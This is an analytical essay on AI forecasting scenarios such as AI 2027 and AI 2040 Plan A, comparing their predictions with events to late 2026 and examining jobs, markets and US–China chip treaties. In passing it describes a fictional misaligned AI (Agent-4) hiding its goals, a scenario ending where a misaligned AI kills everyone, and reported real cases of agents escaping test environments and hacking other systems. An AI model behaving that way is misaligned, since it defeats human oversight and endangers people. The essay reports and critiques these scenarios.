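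The shared plot gives figures for the world's capital spending on AI in 2026 ($1 trillion) and AI's share of American power capacity (2.5%), but it leaves out people's wages, as well as schools, care homes and mayors. Care is a serious omission, because an AI that works on a screen can't bathe anyone, and many displaced office workers might end up in care jobs. Other countries mostly appear as allies to placate or, in Taiwan's case, as the source of the chips. India is mentioned once, in a list of countries that want a pause.

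### One release, five accounts

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public in July 2027. It costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee, so any firm can buy cheap office work. The first two accounts in the table follow the scenario's plot, and the other three are invented.

| Who tells it | What they report in July 2027 | What they can't see |
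|---|---|---|
| A manager at OpenBrain | The new model beats everything its rivals sell, and investors are delighted | Which customers will use it to cut staff |
| A White House official | Terrorists with a stolen copy could design a biological weapon, and voters dislike the company | What a family gives up first when one income stops |
| A payroll clerk in Ohio | Her firm has withdrawn its advertisement for a second clerk, and she now checks the software's work | A stronger model has been running inside OpenBrain since March |
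| Her son, aged seventeen | His teachers no longer know which degree to recommend | Whether any office job will exist when he graduates |
| A team leader at an outsourcing firm in Pune | An American client wants a third off the price of its contract | Whether anyone in Washington gave India a thought |

The clerk can report things that official statistics would miss for months, such as a vacancy that disappears without anyone losing a job, or an argument at home about whether a degree is still worth the money. But if her employer sets its budget once a year, it might not dismiss her until January 2028, a month after superintelligence arrives. A writer who followed her through 2027 would have little else to tell about AI until the outcome was settled.

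She also can't be sure why things happen to her. If the firm lets her go, the reason might be the software, a bad year or a manager who dislikes her, and she would see nothing at work to suggest that Agent-4 was misaligned. One family's experience is also a poor guide to a country's. Brain partly solves these problems by having his narrator look back from much later in life, and Robinson partly solves them by using many witnesses.

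### Lawyers, doctors and mathematicians

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future* (2025), which runs to 2040, describes a similar model release in late 2026. Many people in Silicon Valley declare the new model AGI and expect it to automate all office jobs immediately. It falls short "in a hundred subtle ways", mainly because it is unreliable at using computers and at long tasks. Laine extends current trends and makes deliberately specific guesses about where they lead. He moves between industries and professions, whereas Kokotajlo's team mostly follows one company.

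In Laine's account, AI could do most legal work by the end of 2025, but laws in many countries protect lawyers by forbidding it. Young lawyers and analysts suffer first, because firms find it much easier not to hire people than to fire them. Only Singapore and Estonia try AI doctor's appointments on any real scale in 2026. One surprising success is a new kind of call centre, where people wait to put confused AI agents back on task. The point about hiring is useful for anyone writing about protests, because graduates who never get a first job have no laid-off colleagues to march with.

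Laine also imagined Google DeepMind's AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous open questions in mathematics. He expected little immediate effect beyond more existential crises than usual among doctoral students. A story told from inside DeepMind could easily have ended with the prize, but Laine's continues. By 2028, thousands of former programmers and mathematicians have little to do while AIs do their work, and they help open-source projects stay only about six months behind on tools for proving that code is correct.

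Laine doesn't address any particular decision-maker. One reader took his scenario as a reason for governments to start planning now for the end of office work.

### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) reaches households by following the money. According to Fortune (2026), its authors were James Van Geelen, who founded the firm, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, and Van Geelen spent 100 hours on it. They wrote it for investors, as a memo looking back from June 2028, and called it a scenario and not a prediction. Their method was to assume that AI does as well as its keenest backers hope, then ask what happens to everybody's income:

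1. AI agents get better at office work, and firms cut staff.
2. The firms spend part of the savings on more AI. One that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, although its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.
3. Dismissed workers take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 starts driving for Uber and makes $45,000, and newcomers like her push down other drivers' pay.
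4. These workers spend less. This hurts more than their numbers suggest, because the top tenth of earners account for over half of American consumer spending.
5. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue, so they cut more staff and buy more AI.

By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and American shares have fallen 38% since October 2026. Families with excellent credit are draining their savings to pay their mortgages. The government collects less tax just as more people need its help, and protesters block the entrances to OpenAI and Anthropic for three weeks. Indian IT companies lose their American contracts, and the rupee falls 18% against the dollar in four months.

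All this is much closer to the clerk's view than to OpenBrain's. Yet the woman driving for Uber gets only a few lines before the narrator moves on to the "second-order math". An investor needs to know what she will stop buying, but not who looks after her children while she drives, because that doesn't affect the share price.

The memo's weakest claim is that the spiral has "no natural brake". It uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But someone buys nearly everything counted in GDP, and someone receives the money. The owners of data centres might spend a smaller part of each dollar than a dismissed manager would have, but they would also invest, and competition between automated firms would push prices down. The government could also send people money, as it did during the pandemic. Any of these might be too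 weak or too late, and the memo believably depicts politicians failing to agree, but that is far from showing that nothing could stop the spiral.

Two replies came quickly. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight. Another Fortune (2026) article said the rebuttal had dismantled the memo using real-time economic data. Such data can show that the spiral had not begun in February 2026, but the memo already says so in its closing lines. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* kept the memo's premise and format but reached the opposite conclusion. Together, the two memos suggest that a household couldn't tell from good forecasts of AI's abilities alone whether it will be richer or poorer.

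### What the market did

Citrini published its scenario on Sunday 22 February. The next day the S&P 500 fell by more than 1% and the Dow by 1.7%, according to Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026). *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) listed three software companies that each lost over 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

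The memo was only part of the reason share prices fell. Traders were also trying to work out what changes to American tariffs would mean, and Oninvest linked IBM's 13% fall to new features that Anthropic had announced for its programming tool. The falls in delivery and payments shares, which Vlastelica and Ford reported in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, are better evidence of the memo's influence. The memo had singled out both groups, and a programming tool gave investors no obvious reason to sell either. The episode shows that a story about workers and their spending can affect powerful people within a day, at least if it reaches them as a story about their investments. It isn't evidence that the memo is right about 2028.

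### Scenarios for people who make policy

The Centre for Future Generations built its five scenarios mainly around whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings, and the centre wants policymakers to look for policies that work across all of them. It is particularly worried about Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers.

In the scenario "Plateau", progress slows in late 2026, which leaves room to describe people whom Kokotajlo's team barely mentions. In one ending, most people have time to adapt, and doctors learn to cross-check the AI's recommendations. In the other, hackers use freely available models to attack shops and town governments, small firms have to pay for protection, and older people feel increasingly shut out. But even here the characters are groups such as "older adults" rather than named people with everyday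 concerns like paying rent.

The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is for civil servants who want to test a policy. Experts voted on which five futures to include, so its viewpoint is closer to a committee's than to that of someone living in one of those futures.

In *AI Pathways*, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on new technologies, asked what people could build instead of racing towards general AI. One of its two pathways relies on AI tools that stay under human direction, and the other on many decentralised projects that favour defensive technology. *AI Pathways* is therefore more useful to researchers and funders deciding what to build than to readers who want to know what will probably happen.

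### Can the clerk change the ending?

If takeoff is fast, there is a good case for giving the public only 6% of the plot, because a forecaster should follow whoever can change the outcome. A payroll clerk has no say in what happens to Agent-4. Even OpenBrain's rivals, which have money and lobbyists, ask for regulation in July 2027 but are too late. The case is weaker when the transition is longer. *AI 2040* covers about fourteen years, so it should give jobs and income more than a sentence.

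The reply is that public reaction determines what the few can do, and the plot of *AI 2027* partly supports this. The White House sets up the Oversight Committee because it is worried about misalignment, OpenBrain's power and more ordinary problems such as lost jobs. Without the leak and the anger that follows, there might have been no committee and no vote. But the same anger precedes both endings, so it can't alone explain why they differ.

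The most effective protest in the story comes from OpenBrain's own employees. The White House wants to replace the company's chief executive but backs off when they object. This is a little odd, because by June most of them can no longer contribute anything useful to the research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't explain why the employees' anger still matters so much in October.

Laine gave a similar reply to a commenter who predicted that AI companies would supplant the American government. He expected politicians to recognise a threat to their own power, and thought that leaders' beliefs about themselves would also restrain them. He cited *Moral Capital*, Christopher Brown's history of the British campaign against slavery. As he summarised it, early opposition owed more to Britons' sense of themselves as a uniquely liberal people than to arguments about the welfare of slaves. If he is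 right, a country's culture can influence even a committee of ten that decides in an afternoon, because the members grew up in that culture.

Protest, unlike culture, depends on people knowing that something is happening. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, which gives officials some "breathing room before any job loss". The secrecy also delays the warning that job losses would have given everyone else. The public first gets an AI that can do office work cheaply in July, about three months before the vote and five months before superintelligence. Citrini Research imagined a much longer warning, with companies selling their AI openly and layoffs starting in early 2026. In that scenario, Washington is still arguing over two proposals to share the proceeds more than two years later.

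## How AI 2027 compares with events up to late 2026

The story in *AI 2027* covers 32 months, from its publication in April 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence in December 2027. By December 2026, 20 of those months had passed, so readers can now compare the story's pace with that of real events. The pace matters because how much warning people get depends on how fast events move.

### Turning predictions into a pace

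In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave each numerical prediction in AI 2027 a pace, which measures how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. They wanted to know how late predictions were, and counting hits and misses would treat one that came true a month late as a failure. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. If the scenario reaches a figure after six months and the real world takes nine, the pace is six divided by nine, or 0.67.

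Over such short periods, a vague date in a forecast can change the measured pace of progress. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review written after six months, noted that an AI beat the scenario's August score for computer use on 3 October, 183 days after the scenario's publication. August began 120 days after publication and ended 150 days after it. Progress was therefore at 66% of the scenario's pace if the forecast meant the start of August, or 82% if it meant the end.

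The February grading used 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power, so a plain average would have measured data centres more than AI's abilities. The forecasters instead averaged within each category and then across categories. This gave 58% to 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They reasonably preferred the lower, less flattering figure because they are much less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there will be.

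In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for its projections. But by then it had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which AI had fallen well short of. Part of the rise may come from grading a different set of predictions.

### Revenue on time, test scores late

| Category | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
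| Programming test (SWE-bench Verified) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion in 2025 | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Computing power | rapid growth | mostly on pace, but perhaps no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| Speed-up of AI research | rising steadily through 2025 | far behind |

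Other forecasters also overestimated scores on the programming test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on a survey of 421 forecasters whose median guess for the end of 2025 was 88%, while the best score was 80.9%. Progress on time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, was 104% of the predicted pace using a curve from AI 2027's own model, and 66% using the mistaken curve first posted on its website.

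Revenue has since kept pace with the scenario, in which the leading company reaches $55 billion a year in 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, so the larger of the two must have been making at least $50 billion.

The forecasters thought AI 2027's chapter on early 2026, about the automation of programming, was very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong, because China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects into one. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the story. In the story, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it, but the real leader was at most two months ahead. The forecasters doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the security level OpenBrain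 has by mid-2026, since neither was yet safe from AI agents.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog commented that companies were releasing their best programming models within about a month of finishing them, and one of the forecasters agreed. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for much longer.

The largest numerical error concerned public opinion. In the story, a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem by October 2027. According to Epoch AI, only 0.625% named computers or advancing technology in late 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw no progress on their own measure by August 2026. There is a case for leaving this error out of estimates of how fast AI is improving, since voters' worries don't affect how well a model programs. It matters more for the plot, where public anger helps bring about the committee that holds the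 vote.

### A starting estimate that was too high

The progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up AI research, also fell far behind the forecast. As of February, it was advancing at only about 17% of the predicted pace. One critic argued that this mattered more than everything else on the list, because all of the story's 2027 events depend on AI speeding up its own development.

Much of the low score comes from a revised estimate of how much AI tools were already helping researchers in early 2025. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, they thought the boost was noticeable, but they lowered their estimate after a METR trial in which programmers worked 19% slower with AI. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year.

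A hypothetical example shows how this affects the grade. Suppose the scenario has a multiplier of 1.20 in April, rising to 1.40 in December, and the forecasters later decide that the real figures were 1.05 and 1.25. The multiplier rises by 0.20 in both cases, but the revised December figure is only a quarter of the way from 1.20 to 1.40, so progress is graded at 25% of the scenario's pace.

Replying to a reader, one of the forecasters said this was "arguably" too harsh. I think that's right about the pace, but the mistake was still real because they built the later figures on the wrong starting point. A late start also has a different effect from slow growth. If AI's contribution doubles every five months but started at half the assumed level, events stay five months behind the forecast. The measured pace then rises from 44% of the forecast pace after nine months to 84% after 32, even though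 growth hasn't sped up.

Nobody knows the true multiplier very well. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at programming, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. But the earlier figure was a median for 30 heavy users, and the later one was a different kind of average. Employees of an AI company may also overrate its product. A newer METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. All these figures are for programming, and the effect on research as a whole is smaller.

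### Stretching 32 months

The simplest way to correct AI 2027 is to stretch its timeline. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after April 2025. At 65% of that pace, superintelligence would take about 49 months and arrive in May 2029. At 75%, it would take about 43 months and arrive in November 2028.

Projecting the rest of AI 2027's timeline from its pace so far assumes that later events will be delayed by the same proportion as earlier ones. But events move fast in the story's 2027 because AI does the research, and we can't tell from a slow start how fast that research will go once it begins.

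In the story, 23 months pass before AI can replace the best programmers, in March 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months, until March 2028. What follows depends on takeoff:

- If it takes nine months, as in the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2028.
- If it takes two years, which is Lifland's median, it arrives in March 2030.
- If it takes ten years, which Lifland considers unlikely but possible, it arrives in 2038.

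The uniform stretch gives a date between the first two, but only because it happens to imply a takeoff of about 14 months. One uncertain estimate can change the length of takeoff a lot. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's model gives a takeoff of one year, or 1.75 years if he adopts Lifland's earlier estimate of how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments.

There are two reasons to expect a late start to mean a slower takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks the start date and the speed of takeoff are closely linked. First, if automating programming needs much more computing power and better methods than expected, the steps after it probably will too. Second, companies can't keep increasing their spending and hiring at the present rate into the 2030s. After allowing for this limit on growth, the February grading put takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030, compared with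 late 2027 to mid-2029 from simply stretching the scenario's timeline.

### The forecasters' new dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland now forecast an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. This is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder in the story. Their dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The later medians that Lifland gave AXRP date from before this update.)

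They had two main reasons. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. Unlike the first change, which follows a measurement, this one rests on his judgement of a single model. It reduces the number of doublings still needed by more than one and a half.

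In August they added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second is easy to reproduce. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that the speed-up is a factor of 2 today, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. That puts the automated coder in May 2028. If today's speed-up is 1.2, the date becomes May 2029, and if it is 4, September 2027. The full model gives somewhat earlier dates because it lets the growth accelerate.

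Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar answers and became a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he supplied the guesses for each method himself. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog also doubted that revenue is a good indicator of ability, since a company can sell more AI without getting closer to AI that works without human programmers.

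One of these readers noticed that Kokotajlo had moved his most likely year from 2027 to 2028 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Kokotajlo still gave such AI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a law that delayed AI by three years would not count against them. This makes the forecasts more useful for deciding whether to pass such a law but harder to check afterwards.

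### Outside scorekeepers

An independent online tracker divides the scenario into 53 predictions. In April 2026 its creator rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of all the predictions, or 87% if the emerging and not yet testable ones are left out. The creator also thought that risks were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before Agent-2 could do something similar in the story.

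A grade can also depend on how ambiguous claims are interpreted. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which graded a different AI forecast, interpreted them as a careful reader would have when they first appeared, rather than in the way that was easiest to defend later. That seems a good rule for *AI 2027* too, especially when the people grading it also wrote it.

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours. In a central version of the original *AI 2027* model, AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Going from 27 hours to 120 takes a little over two doublings, or almost eight months at the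 current rate, and reaching 80% reliability would take longer. This is only a rough comparison, because METR used new and harder tasks and companies may have better models that they haven't released. It still suggests that the good grade for time horizons in February was partly due to timing, since the model's curve gets steeper and was easier to keep up with in 2025 than it will be in 2027.

Most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with strong records on other subjects) and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. *Hurtling through 2026* made a forecast about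 time horizons in January that already looked too cautious by early March. *AI 2027* has been too fast by perhaps a quarter, which is a good result compared with these other forecasts.

### What a good early record supports

So far, nearly all the evidence concerns measurable things, such as revenue, chips and test scores. The AIs' motives, the committee's vote and the two endings all come later. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, the vote would fall in August 2028, and at 65% it would fall in February 2029.

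The accuracy of AI 2027's early predictions should still change some people's minds. Suppose that in April 2025 a reader gave a 50% chance to AI stalling, 30% to AI improving quickly but staying under control, and 20% to AI improving quickly and taking over. Suppose also that the progress of the next twenty months had a 10% chance if AI was going to stall and an 80% chance under each of the other two outcomes. The reader should now give the three outcomes about 11%, 53% and 36%. Takeover has become more likely only because stalling has become less likely. It is still two-thirds as likely as the controlled future, because the progress was equally likely under both.

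In the survey that Epoch AI described, participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. This is some evidence that a year of good forecasts about test scores does little to show who is right about the longer term.

The claims about motives are even harder to grade. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post on LessWrong pointed out that nobody can measure a model's alignment the way they can measure its programming score. Good behaviour doesn't settle the question, because a model could be hiding its goals, as Agent-4 does in the story. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. These incidents are serious and make some of the story's warnings more believable, but they don't show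 that the agents had a long-term plan to take control from their makers. An agent might break out because it is single-mindedly trying to finish its task.

Some of the early errors also matter for the later plot. In the scenario, OpenBrain's managers keep using Agent-4 partly because a unified Chinese project is two months behind them. China has not united its projects, and the closest competition is between American companies. That competition could put just as much pressure on a real committee to keep using a system like Agent-4, or it could mean that no single committee has the power to decide.

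AI 2027's darker ending concludes with a misaligned AI killing everyone. Lifland told AXRP that he gives less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would do this, since keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. He recalled that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

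## AI 2040, a transition written as a recommendation (2026)

*AI 2027* gave no advice. Larsen, Lifland, Kokotajlo and three colleagues then spent most of a year working out what governments should do about the risk of extinction, and the AI Futures Project published their answer on 9 July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. The new scenario starts on much the same course as *AI 2027*, and its world would reach superintelligence in 2030 without a deal between America and China.

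The AI Futures Project recommends the deal and predicts its effects, but the two are hard to separate. Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped criticise drafts, called the result "selective optimism", because he couldn't tell which events people should aim for and which the team had included for realism. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that many readers had the same trouble. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the two kinds of event.

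In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has five options:

- Plan A: slow down together with China.
- Plan B: sabotage rival projects, above all China's, to buy time.
- Plan C: spend America's lead on safety, roughly as in *AI 2027* but with more foresight.
- Plan D: race to superintelligence.
- Plan S: shut down the development of stronger AI.

The team doesn't expect Plan A to happen, though accounts of its odds differ. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* gives 3–15% for Plan A and 25–50% for the race. The looser wording of the first estimate may explain some of the gap. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Using the 5–20% estimate,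 the chance that the world adopts Plan A and avoids catastrophe is between 4% and 17%.

### 2029 and 2030: counting the chips

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. The scenario assumes that America acts wisely but doesn't assume the same of China, so it has to explain why China would sign. According to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the team's reasons are that Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI and that China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

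Two critics whom Mowshowitz cites thought China would never accept a deal that kept it in second place. Plan A is closer to equality, because the two countries see each other's research and raise the limits on AI at the same rate. It may be harder to persuade America to give up its lead. Kokotajlo's precedent is the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while Soviet spies were stealing from the Manhattan Project. But those governments had an enemy that was already attacking them, and officials in 2029 might still doubt that superintelligence is dangerous.

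The two countries first take joint control of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a handful of companies design or make them. Then they look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records help locate many of the rest. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The countries move these chips to licensed sites where each can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

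Training stops everywhere while governments negotiate. When it resumes, companies must publish how they train their models and let outsiders see what happens in their research clusters, although customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo wants people to know exactly what values a company is putting into its AIs.

The team assumes that China hides the other 1.5% of its chips and uses them to build a secret military AI. It calculates that this project would take more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion. The open race in the scenario takes only about a year from the same starting point, and one reader found the difference baffling, but the hidden project has far less hardware. If progress depended only on chips, work that takes a year with all the world's chips would take 67 years with 1.5% of them, and 1.5% of China's chips is a much smaller share of the world's total.

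Published research would help the cheats, who could copy every new method instead of developing it. The team therefore advises companies to keep the weights of their best models secret. A downloaded model could save a covert project years, because on the scenario's default path AI takes only two months to go from beating top experts to superintelligence. This reason is quoted in *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest with extracts from the plan.

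The plan also has China build its new data centres in Canada and America build its own in Mongolia, where the other side's army can easily reach them. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian troops would move to seize the Chinese machines, so China would destroy them first. America would likewise destroy its own machines in Mongolia. The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

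The aim is to put both countries back roughly where they started. But computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo thinks a race that restarted later might have ten or even a hundred times as much. Tom Davidson, one of the plan's critics, called this the "dry tinder" problem. If leaders hesitated to destroy such expensive machines, Plan A would have made the eventual race faster. Another critic didn't think Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, however good the terms.

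### The early 2030s: a rising limit

The team expects a long halt in AI progress to fail even after the two governments have the chips under control, partly because treaties lapse. START and its successor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. During a halt, the hidden project would also keep working and training would get cheaper. If the cost of training a particular AI halved every year, a system that cost $1 billion in 2030 would cost about $1 million in 2040. Inspectors would then have to search universities as well as giant data centres.

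In "AI 2040", companies are allowed to train stronger AIs from the early 2030s, up to a limit that the United States and China raise together. The existing companies still train the AIs and sell the results, but only from monitored sites. Dozens of other companies catch up because they can read how the leaders did it. The remaining countries have little say in the rules but follow them in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

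Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and says it would be much better for the world if they left those until last. Plan A nearly reverses the order. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about five months after the first cheap AI replacement for office workers. In Plan A the gap is most of a decade, which is long enough for a couple of elections and for workers to change careers, if other careers still exist.

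### The mid-2030s: $1.6 million each

Around 2035 the governments stop raising the limit. By then the AIs match or beat top human experts, work faster and cost less, and their population doubles once or twice a year. The economy was already growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33. Countries agree to hold growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for computing power, which fixes the total and lets countries sell permits to one another.

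The cap is meant to prevent a new arms race. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, America would have grown about nine times as much as China and could crush it. Governments also confine the fastest growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. Even so, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement. That is an average of about 70% a year.

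Many people who accept the rest of the scenario doubt its growth forecast. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who helps organisations deploy AI, argued that liability, purchasing rules and undocumented know-how slow adoption however capable the model is, and that better models had so far increased the number of people needed to install them. Mowshowitz agreed that the forecast was probably too optimistic but thought the plan would survive much slower growth. That seems right for the part of the plan that deals with chips, since the danger from a misaligned AI doesn't depend on how quickly hospitals buy it. The case is weaker for the dividend, because growth is supposed to pay for it.

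In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, down from 62% in 2027. The government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend". It starts in 2033 at $25,000 per person, the figure Brain proposed thirty years earlier, and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

The team adjusts these dollar figures for a collapse in prices, which happens because robots make most goods so cheaply. Suppose a basket of ordinary goods that used to cost $100 costs $1 in 2035. Someone who receives $16,000 that year can buy as much as $1.6 million would have bought before, so the adjusted figure is $1.6 million, even though she receives fewer actual dollars than in 2033. A fixed sum would mean very little with prices changing this fast, so the government ties the dividend to computing power and raises it as factories produce more.

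Even after the adjustment, the increase is hard to reconcile with the cap on growth. The dividend rises 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles every year only quadruples. The rest would have to come from paying out a much larger share of output, or from the way the adjustment treats goods whose prices have fallen almost to zero. The $1.6 million is best read as a promise that people can have nearly anything robots can make. It doesn't extend to things robots can't make more of, such as houses on a particular beach, because everyone bidding for them has the same $1.6 million.

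In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox posted, Kokotajlo said that people in 2037 would feel incredibly rich and could live in new apartment buildings built by armies of robots. He was vaguer about the rest, but he expects the present political factions to disappear and new ideologies to replace many of the old ones as people respond to new ideas, many of them discovered by AIs. People would still think at their usual speed, which would slow social change, but they would be talking to assistants that think 100 times faster. He finds the prospect "bewildering and scary" but possibly good.

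The scenario depends on voters and politicians approving all this. Alexander admits that the team's "excuse" is a new kind of AI forecaster, consulted by voters and the press, that can show convincingly that the alternatives are worse. But in the mid-2030s nobody has yet proved that AIs at this level are aligned, which is why the plan keeps them under guard. Voters would therefore be taking advice on how to vote from AIs that their country still needed to confine. Total transparency helps, since outsiders could look for hidden biases in how a company trained its forecaster, but only if they know what to look for.

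### 2040: the handover

The pause gives researchers time to solve alignment with help from AIs they don't fully trust. Companies keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres, have people and rival companies' AIs check their work, and require them to reason in a form humans can read. These safeguards would not contain a superintelligence, so nobody builds one yet.

Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve the problem in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed might solve it in a few years, since they would do 100 billion researcher-years of work each year. But more researchers would help only if somebody can tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct. Nate Soares of MIRI expects the humans and AIs to agree on wrong answers and press ahead. The plan lets governments extend the pause indefinitely if the evidence is poor, but they might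 not. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks the world won't solve these problems in time.

In the scenario, this happens around 2040. Governments then give aligned AIs control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes nuclear weapons, while people keep the "policy layer". An American president could still make most day-to-day decisions, but if he tried to launch missiles or stage a coup, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

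Superintelligence follows almost immediately. Alexander explains that this is "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. Ngo wanted a slower handover, and Mowshowitz writes that the authors would prefer one too. So the 2040 in the title is partly a narrative convenience, as 2027 was in the earlier title. This is a bigger flaw in a recommendation, because readers will reasonably assume that the authors recommend taking the most dangerous step at the speed they describe.

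### Galaxies in the epilogue

The main text ends at about this point and leaves the settlement of space to the epilogue and a supplement. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says on Astral Codex Ten that the team took this material out of the main text because they worried that descriptions of the kind of auction used to divide up galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. This is his own account, not an official one.

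The team did describe an end state, but put it where the readers it most wanted to persuade were least likely to look. That fits badly with Alexander's argument that nobody can regulate AI well without knowing what they are aiming for. Still, an official can support counting chips without having an opinion about galaxies, and might well stop reading a document that covered both.

In the epilogue, everyone has a claim on resources in space, under universal rights that forbid slavery and torture. People may sell their claims for things on Earth, so those who were rich before superintelligence can buy up other people's galaxies, and the inequality becomes permanent. The epilogue presents this as tolerable because even the poorest would be very rich by the standards of 2026.

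One critic, who would still feel lucky to get this future, thought AI 2040 shouldn't treat its unequal distribution of resources as acceptable. A second mansion adds little to anyone's life, but more energy could let a person live and think for longer. By the critic's reasoning, someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times longer than someone with one. The critic also worried that if the distribution freezes when superintelligence arrives, everyone has a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand and to fight any safety rule that delays their profits. The closest precedent the critic could find was Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people sold their vouchers for shares in state companies at low prices and a few buyers ended up in control.

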